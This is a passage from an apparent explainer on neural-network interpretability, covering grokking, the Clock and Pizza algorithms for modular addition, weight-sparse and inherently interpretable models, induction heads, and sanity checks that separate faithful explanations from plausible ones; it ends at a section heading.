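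The researchers also altered the network and measured the change in its loss, which approaches zero as the network grows more confident in the right answers. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, whereas removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

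Once they knew which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues re-examined the long period of training when nothing seemed to happen. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies lowered its performance more and more, so the mechanism that depended on them was already forming gradually. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what remained of its memorised answers.

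Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking all the weights slightly. The network can answer the training questions with smaller weights by using the circles than by memorising, so weight decay favours the circles. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen questions improved together, without a delay. One limitation is that the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

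Vikrant Varma and colleagues later described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. Barez and colleagues note that this account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples, and in "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless classify the account as non-ontic, and therefore not mechanistic in their sense, because efficiency is a quantity the theorists proposed and not a part of the network.

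### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the method of adding angles its usual name, the Clock. They pointed out that it requires the network to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention is the obvious place to do this, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. So they trained some networks with n = 59 whose attention weighted every token equally, whatever the input. Before its MLP, such a network can only add the two points as arrows from the centre of the circle. It still learned to answer every question correctly, and Zhong and colleagues called its method the Pizza.

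With n = 7 again, an arrow of length 1 from the centre to 5 points at 257.1°, and another to 4 points at 205.7°. Adding them gives an arrow that points halfway between them, at 231.4°. This is half of 462.9°, the total of the two angles, so its direction still contains the information the network needs.

The arrow's length, however, depends on the angle θ between the two original arrows. Each original arrow makes an angle of θ/2 with the line halfway between them, so it contributes cos(θ/2) along that line. Their sideways parts are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the sum has length 2cos(θ/2). If the two numbers are d steps apart, counting the shorter way round, then θ = 2πd/7 and the length is 2cos(πd/7). The length is 2 when the numbers are equal, 1.80 when d = 1, 1.25 when d = 2, and 0.45 when d = 3.

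The sum 1 + 1 also has the answer 2, but its arrow points to 51.4°, exactly opposite the arrow for 5 + 4. The arrows for all pairs with the same answer lie along one line through the centre but may point either way, so the network has to find the line and ignore the direction. Zhong and colleagues chose the name "Pizza" because the points nearest to each line form two opposite slices.

Absolute values are useful here because they remove the sign, and neurons can produce them easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues give a sample circuit that relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being roughly equal to cos 2t, so a few absolute values can approximately double an angle. For 5 and 4, the circuit gives about 100° instead of the exact 102.9°. The nearest other answers, 1 and 3, are at 51.4° and 154.3°, so the error doesn't change the answer.

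The method works less well when the arrows are short. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza with the average of the two arrows, which is half as long as their sum, so its score for each answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πd/7)|. Both 3 + 6 and 5 + 4 give 2, but for 3 + 6, where d = 3, the right answer scores only 0.08 above the nearest wrong answers, compared with 0.34 for 5 + 4. The problem is worse on a clock face of 12, because opposite numbers cancel completely. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both end up at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them.

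More circles solve this problem too. On a circle with k = 2, every number sits at twice its former angle, so numbers that were 3 steps apart are now 6 steps apart, which is 1 step the other way round. With n = 7, the lengths are:

| Difference between the numbers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 1.25 |

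Every pair of numbers has a short arrow on at most one circle and a long arrow on another. A network that uses the Clock needs several circles only to widen the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. A network that uses the Pizza needs them for that reason too, but also because each circle works poorly for some pairs.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting their trained networks down to a few circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the questions right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with all six it got 100%. The network with ordinary attention needed only three to get everything right. For single circles from the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

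They also tested whether the two inputs were interchangeable. If only the sum of the arrows matters, a small change to the embedding of *a* should affect a score exactly as the same change to the embedding of *b* does. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network reached 99% and the ordinary one 33%.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with varying amounts of ordinary attention between these extremes. Networks with little attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more tended towards the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both methods on different circles, and many others used neither in any obvious way. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks, and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones, had embeddings that formed clean circles. Zhong and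 colleagues left the others for future study.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Many researchers hope that similar networks with similar training data will form similar circuits, an idea known as universality. If they don't, researchers will have to explain each new network from scratch. *The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to undermine this hope, because two nearly identical networks had apparently learned different ways to do the same simple sum.

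The evidence from related tasks was also weak. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues claimed that a general version of the circle method explains how networks learn to combine rearrangements of a list, a task with rules similar to those of addition. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the differences were superficial. They trained many transformers, and many simpler networks without attention, and examined the total that reaches each neuron before the neuron replaces negative values with zero. In the first layer, this total was nearly always a wave in a plus a wave in b:

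cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. Nothing in this formula multiplies a by b.

They compare what the neurons do with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, each neuron is active for a group of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow these down to one answer.

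When n is 66, a wave with k = 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron with that frequency can sort numbers exactly by their remainder after division by 6. Networks trained with this n used frequencies that give exact groups more often than others. When n is prime, as 59 and 113 are, no such groups exist, so the neurons respond to looser groups of numbers that are close together on their circle. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of n, and the number in trained networks closely matched this prediction.

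This is a real regularity, but it doesn't settle whether the Clock and the Pizza are different, because any two mechanisms look alike under a loose enough template. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that allows different details, and they still treat the Clock and the Pizza as two circuits that fit it.

In December 2025, several of the same researchers took up the remaining question in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposedly a Clock and the other a Pizza. In each network, they took all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency and recorded the total input to each neuron for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points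 varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

That figure alone would not distinguish the two methods, because a Clock would also need only two directions, but the shape the pairs form does. In a Clock, all pairs with the same answer should land on the same point on the rim, so the 3,481 pairs would form a ring of 59 points. In both networks the pairs filled a disc, with pairs of nearly opposite numbers close to the centre, as they would if the network had simply added the arrows. The neurons of the supposed Clock were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a mark of the Pizza.

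The formula for the neurons explains the disc. If a neuron's two shifts are equal, its total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = X cos φ − Y sin φ,

where X and Y are the coordinates of the sum of the two arrows. Such a neuron has no information about a and b apart from that sum. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons together preserve the coordinates of both numbers separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the shifts, neurons of this kind produce either a disc or a torus and never the ring of a Clock.

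They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found that the two shifts were usually nearly equal with either kind of attention. Networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side did learn the torus. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

This seems right about the Clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it, but "the same mechanism" is a little too strong. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also had a term that depends directly on a + b, which the Clock would supply. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this to mean that attention does a small amount of multiplying. When they recalculated Zhong's test of whether the inputs are interchangeable, the two kinds of network still differed considerably on average, though the test could not classify every network correctly. Their theorem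 assumes that the neurons receive clean waves, so it doesn't apply directly to networks that lack them. It would be safer to say that these networks use variants of one mechanism, and that attention changes the details.

### What is left of the 2023 account

Much of what Nanda and colleagues reported has held up. The network places numbers on circles, uses a few frequencies, and produces final scores close to a sum of cosines that peaks at the right answer. Their account of how grokking unfolds also stands, because it depends on which frequencies the network uses, not on how it combines them.

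The explanation of the middle step has not held up as well. Nanda and colleagues said that the attention and MLP layers together carry out the multiplications in the trigonometric identities. Zhong and colleagues specified that attention does the multiplying, so that the MLP receives the sum of the angles already computed. It now appears that the MLP mostly receives a sum of arrows, and that the angle of the answer emerges when the neurons replace negative totals with zero.

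The original tests could not have revealed this. Nanda and colleagues found which circles the network needed by removing frequencies, but a network using the Pizza algorithm with the same five circles would have needed them too. They also replaced the activity of neurons with formulas, which tested what the neurons pass on but not how the neurons computed it.

One of their measurements shows that their network was not an exact Pizza. In an exact Pizza, activity that should match cos(w(a+b)) also varies with the difference between a and b, so a pure cosine could account for at most 8/π² of its variance, or about 81%. They found between 93% and 98%. This doesn't prove that the network was a Clock, because if the two shifts differ somewhat from neuron to neuron, pairs that are weak for one neuron can be strong for another, and the neurons' combined output depends less on the difference. Moisescu-Pareja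 and colleagues suggest that this is partly why networks with ordinary attention look less like Pizzas on Zhong's measures.

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the account matched the network at its beginning and end but not at every stage between. Kästner and Crook's advice to rule out rivals would not have helped much in early 2023, because nobody had yet described the Pizza algorithm and it is hard to design a test against an explanation no one has thought of. The tests therefore did not single out one mechanism, a problem known as identifiability.

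*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, October 2026) still uses the old description of the network of Nanda and colleagues, in which it solves the task with the Clock, though a footnote adds that other algorithms may emerge in other setups. Building on that network, Riemenschneider and Frank trained small transformers on modular arithmetic in two invented languages with no tokens in common, to study how language models carry knowledge from one language to another. When they removed the important frequencies, accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points in every network. This confirms that the networks rely on the circles, but it doesn't show whether they use a Clock or a Pizza, because accuracy would have fallen with either. The choice of algorithm doesn't affect the paper's conclusions about language, which depend on how the network represents the answers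 and not on how it adds the angles.

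## Models built to be readable

Researchers can restrict a model's form before training so that people can read the trained model directly, without the kind of investigation that modular addition required.

### A formula and a tree

Suppose a letting agent wants to estimate monthly rents. A linear regression on past lettings might give

rent = 300 + 12 × area − 20 × distance,

with the rent in pounds, the area in square metres and the distance from the city centre in kilometres. A flat of 50 m² that is 4 km from the centre gets 300 + 600 − 80, or £820. The formula is the whole model. The agent can see that an extra square metre always adds £12 and an extra kilometre always takes off £20.

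A decision tree for the same job might first split flats by whether they are larger than 40 m². If a flat isn't, the estimated rent is £600. If it is, the estimate is £900 within 5 km of the centre and £750 farther out. The agent can follow this too, and can see that, oddly, moving a large flat from 4.9 to 5.1 km from the centre lowers the estimate by £150, while moving it from 1 to 4.9 km changes nothing.

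Formulas and trees both become unreadable as they grow, but in different ways. A regression with 200 features has 200 weights. Each weight has a clear meaning, but nobody can add up 200 products in their head, and many small products may together determine the answer. Including a term for every pair of features adds another 19,900 weights. A tree's number of endpoints can double with each further question, so it has up to 8 after three questions, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty. A single path through the largest of these trees is still only twenty questions long, so a person could check any one estimate without understanding what the tree does in general.

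Even a short formula can mislead people about the world. Suppose every flat in the agent's records has exactly one room for each 20 m². Then the formula

rent = 300 + 8 × area + 80 × rooms − 20 × distance

gives all of them the same rents as before. Someone who reads the original formula will conclude that rooms don't matter, and someone who reads this one will conclude that each room is worth £80. Both are right about the model in front of them, and nothing in the records favours either. The difference appears only with an unusual flat, such as a one-room studio of 60 m², for which the two estimates are £160 apart.

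### Constraints on a neural network

Researchers can also train neural networks under constraints that make them easier to read. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) trained one to detect students who "game" tutoring software by guessing or extracting answers from its hints. Their network receives a record of five actions by a student, each described by yes-or-no features, such as whether the student reused an earlier answer. It learns only patterns of up to three actions.

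Ordinary training would fill these patterns with arbitrary decimals, so Pinto and Paquette added a penalty of |w² − w| for each weight w. The penalty is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and zero only when w is 0 or 1, so each feature ends up either in the pattern or out of it. Another penalty keeps the number of features per action small. They wanted patterns like those a human expert had already written, such as a student clicking through to the last hint, entering a wrong answer, and then entering a similar wrong answer.

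Readable models aren't always less accurate. On the same student records, 13 patterns from the expert scored 0.33 and an earlier machine-learning model scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the labels. A combination of learned classifiers that used the expert's features did slightly better, at 0.38. Size can still be a problem, since Pinto and Paquette's own network has room for 2,048 patterns.

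### Setting most weights to zero

A language model needs far more parts than that. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe the OpenAI work that produced the quotation-mark circuit. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. An ordinary network, in which almost no weight is exactly zero, is "dense" by comparison. The procedure is simple:

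1. An ordinary training step adjusts all the weights.
2. In each table of weights, the program keeps the largest, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. If a table contained only 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.05, and the program had to keep half, then 0.9 and −0.7 would survive.
3. The next training step adjusts all the weights again, including the zeros, so a lost connection can return if its new value is large enough.
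4. The program keeps every weight at first and gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network, so training tends to put each concept in its own part.

To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and similar units) that could still reach a loss of 0.15 with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured the size of the resulting circuit by counting the nonzero weights between its nodes. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller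 than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. But its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably do other things too.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so if this explanation is right, the model should close long nested lists incorrectly. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

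Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability, partly because today's chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

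### Checks and cheaper alternatives

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with three tasks in English and again mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronouns. If the search can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, its success with a real task is weak evidence of how the model does that task.

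Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The problem may also be worse in this version, which set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using averages might have made the circuits more faithful to the model, but the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They accepted the rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance on fresh text, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. One weight, for instance, mattered only at the Python words "import" and "from".

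They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This comparison is good evidence for sparse training because it doesn't depend on finding circuits. But most of the nonzero weights had no such rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Deleting most of the weights from an ordinary trained model would take much less computation than training a sparse one from scratch. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and then retrained them to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining connections fell into clearer groups, but the circuits for particular classes did not shrink. They took up about 15% of the nodes in the original model and slightly more in the pruned ones. Perhaps a network benefits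 from sparsity only if it learns under that constraint, though Zhang's classifiers also kept a far larger share of their weights than OpenAI's sparsest models.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations rather than the weights. In their small model trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active for any token. They had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new pieces of text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted stories equally well, and 50% by chance. Circuits for individual predictions typically needed about 12 neurons.

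Because the real units of this model are known, Korznikov and colleagues also used it to test methods for finding units in other models. Sparse autoencoders recovered the neurons' contributions with an average similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

These models are all small, but Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters. Its last stage adds up contributions from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, plus an unnamed remainder, so people can see exactly how much each concept added to a word's score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average test scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, and that the penalty for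 the constraint stayed small and did not grow with scale. This penalty is far smaller than that of weight sparsity, but the method explains less, because the sum does not show how the transformer beneath it determines which concepts apply.

### Small models as specimens

Another way to get a readable model is to build a tiny one. The best-known discovery from tiny language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. After "red cup blue hat red", it makes "cup" more likely to be the next word.

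This takes two attention steps. In an earlier layer, one head looks back from each token to the token before it and copies that information forward:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | cup | blue | hat | red |
| Preceding token, copied in | none | red | cup | blue | hat |

In a later layer, the induction head works at position 5, where the current token is "red". Its query matches the key of any token that came after "red", here the one at position 2. The head copies that token, "cup", and raises its score. The words themselves don't matter, so the two heads can continue a random sequence that wasn't in the model's training data. A single-layer model can't do this, because the keys need to contain the preceding tokens before the induction head can search them.

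In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs, which were simple enough to analyse mathematically. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads were responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They defined in-context learning as predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

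In the models with more than one layer, this difference rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. Afterwards, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before. One-layer models showed hardly any improvement until the researchers changed the models' attention so that a key could include the preceding token. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such test for their largest models and described the evidence there as only correlational.

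Later work supports part of this proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads form in a modified transformer trained on a very simple task. They found that changes along just three directions in the space of possible weights account for the heads' formation, and that the time the heads take to form grows with the square of the text's length.

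But in-context learning more often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this kind of learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some heads important for such tasks did not behave like induction heads on random repeated sequences.

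Removing induction heads made the models worse at learning from examples, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did serious harm, and the gap widened as models got larger. On the measure from 2022, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Some function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so the simpler induction mechanism may help models learn the function-vector mechanism.

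### From a readable model to an ordinary one

Tiny and sparse models would be of limited interest if they told researchers nothing about the models people use. The hope that they do rests on an argument like this:

1. The readable model and the ordinary model do the same task.
2. They learned it from the same data.
3. Models that learn the same task from the same data use the same mechanism.
4. So the mechanism in the readable model is also the mechanism in the ordinary one.

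Establishing that two models do the same task is harder than it seems, because they can have the same average loss and make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues checked for this and found that their sparse and dense models had difficulty with largely the same tokens. The overlap was about as much as between two dense models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction heads are a less reassuring case, since "in-context learning" turned out to cover two abilities that depend on different heads.

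Researchers can train both models themselves on the same data, but this doesn't help with the largest models. OpenAI trained its sparse transformers on Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. A model trained only on simple text may never need the more complicated methods a large model has to learn.

The weakest premise is that the same task and data lead to the same mechanism. This is false for modular addition, where networks arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc or on a doughnut, depending on how the networks received the pairs. Sparse models give another reason to doubt the premise, because their training rules out tangled solutions that a dense model can use. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones.

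The dense layer may carry out the same steps in a scrambled form, and the scrambling may be milder than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. But researchers can confirm that the steps are the same only by looking for the mechanism in the ordinary model itself. They found induction heads in much larger models this way, though they could not learn from the tiny models how much the heads would matter there.

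There is less evidence that dense models use the circuits found in sparse ones. Dense models also closed long nested lists wrongly, which is consistent with averaging over brackets, but any method that gets weaker in longer texts would fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into its signal for a single one and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, with a signal for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

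They call these results preliminary. The method also works only because the sparse model learns to match one particular dense model. If a sparse model is trained by itself, its circuits may explain only that model.

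## Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. By the standard analysis of the time, activity at some points in the salmon's brain predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the analysis tested thousands of points, and some of them will match any pattern by luck. If researchers run 1,000 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 50 false alarms.

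*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The experimenters gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They found activation patterns that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

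The correlations are false alarms like the salmon's, and a standard correction for the number of tests would probably remove them. The probe's success is real, but it isn't due to anything BERT learned. Even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, so a sentence's activations depend on which words it contains. A probe can learn from labelled examples that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

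An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. "BERT has learned to recognise sentiment" is plausible, but it is false of the random network. An odd explanation can also be faithful, as it would be if the classifier in the classroom game really did recognise astronauts by round glass. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they have to experiment on the model to measure faithfulness.

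### Four kinds of failure

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong.

One is estimation error, where the result would have been different with other data, another random starting point or a proper correction for the number of tests. The salmon is an example.

An explanation can also be unfaithful because of misspecification, which means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. If the explanation has to give each switch a fixed score and add the scores to a constant, the best fit is a constant of 0.5 and a score of zero for both switches. A reader would conclude that neither switch matters, even though the output depends entirely on them.

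Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The Clock and Pizza explanations fit equally well as long as researchers tested only which circles the network needed.

Finally, researchers may make a claim about something they did not measure. The BERT probe measures whether a separate classifier can predict sentiment from the activations. Success is weak evidence that the network itself computes sentiment.

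Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many cases where a measure doesn't support the claim based on it. Misspecification shows up as a poor fit, if researchers report the fit. Non-identifiability is harder to notice because rival explanations may all score perfectly.

### Two paths to one answer

*Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network receives x, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy x, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so the network always outputs x. A researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, and the output doesn't change, because B still equals x. Ablating B alone doesn't change the output either. She might conclude that neither neuron matters, but if she ablates both, the output is always 0.

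An effect is overdetermined when each of several causes would be enough to produce it without the others. This happens in language models, where other parts sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the hydra effect.

Looking for a circuit doesn't solve the researcher's problem, because neuron A alone, neuron B alone, and both together all reproduce the network's behaviour. If she prefers the smallest circuit, A and B are tied, and no other preference can fairly break the tie because the two neurons do exactly the same thing. Both of these smallest circuits are also incomplete, since the network uses two paths.

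She can make progress by forcing a neuron to take a value it would not normally have:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, A forced to 1 | x = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons gives the right answer in every column.

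*Dead Salmons* turns this into a general definition. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the set and D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest score. If the only question is what the network outputs for ordinary inputs, three circuits in the example score 0 and the task is not identifiable. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. The difficulty in a large network is that nobody knows beforehand which questions will separate the rivals.

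### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

The best-known test of this kind concerns saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained photograph classifier with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step, they drew new maps for the same photographs. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones.

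Maps made from the plain gradient, the usual estimate of each pixel's effect on the score, changed when the network's weights were randomized. So did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the last layer of image features. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. In maps from two other popular methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once. People who judged these maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

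In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. Their network memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. The researchers found that the maps that failed looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model or training data.

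*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that these results depend on the task. The researchers made pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different from those for a trained one, so this test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient. The results probably differ because a photograph of one bird contains little for a map to highlight except the bird. A method may therefore pass with one kind of picture and fail with another. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is right, since nobody knows what the correct map of a photograph would be.

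### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds a model's activations and whether its features correspond to something people can describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these measures depend on the model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights.

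For each autoencoder, another language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries. It then read texts in which some words were marked and used its descriptions to judge whether the right words were marked. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers every time a word appeared, so that "cat" looked different each time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

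The control helps explain the result because most entries in the random models responded to only one word or a few. An entry that is active only for "cat" is easy to describe accurately, but the description is of something that was in the text before the model processed it. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the description scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, though they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

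In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as concepts in real text seem to be. They trained autoencoders of four current designs on this data. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

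They also trained autoencoders on a small Google language model while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at, or close to, random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions written by a language model fitted their entries, against 0.90 for normal ones. For whether single entries matched known concepts, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72. For whether changing entries could edit the model's factual knowledge precisely, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

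These numbers are a serious problem for the tests, but not every "random" version was fully random. In one restricted version, each direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point. That leaves considerable room for learning, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter comparison.

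### Counting every circuit

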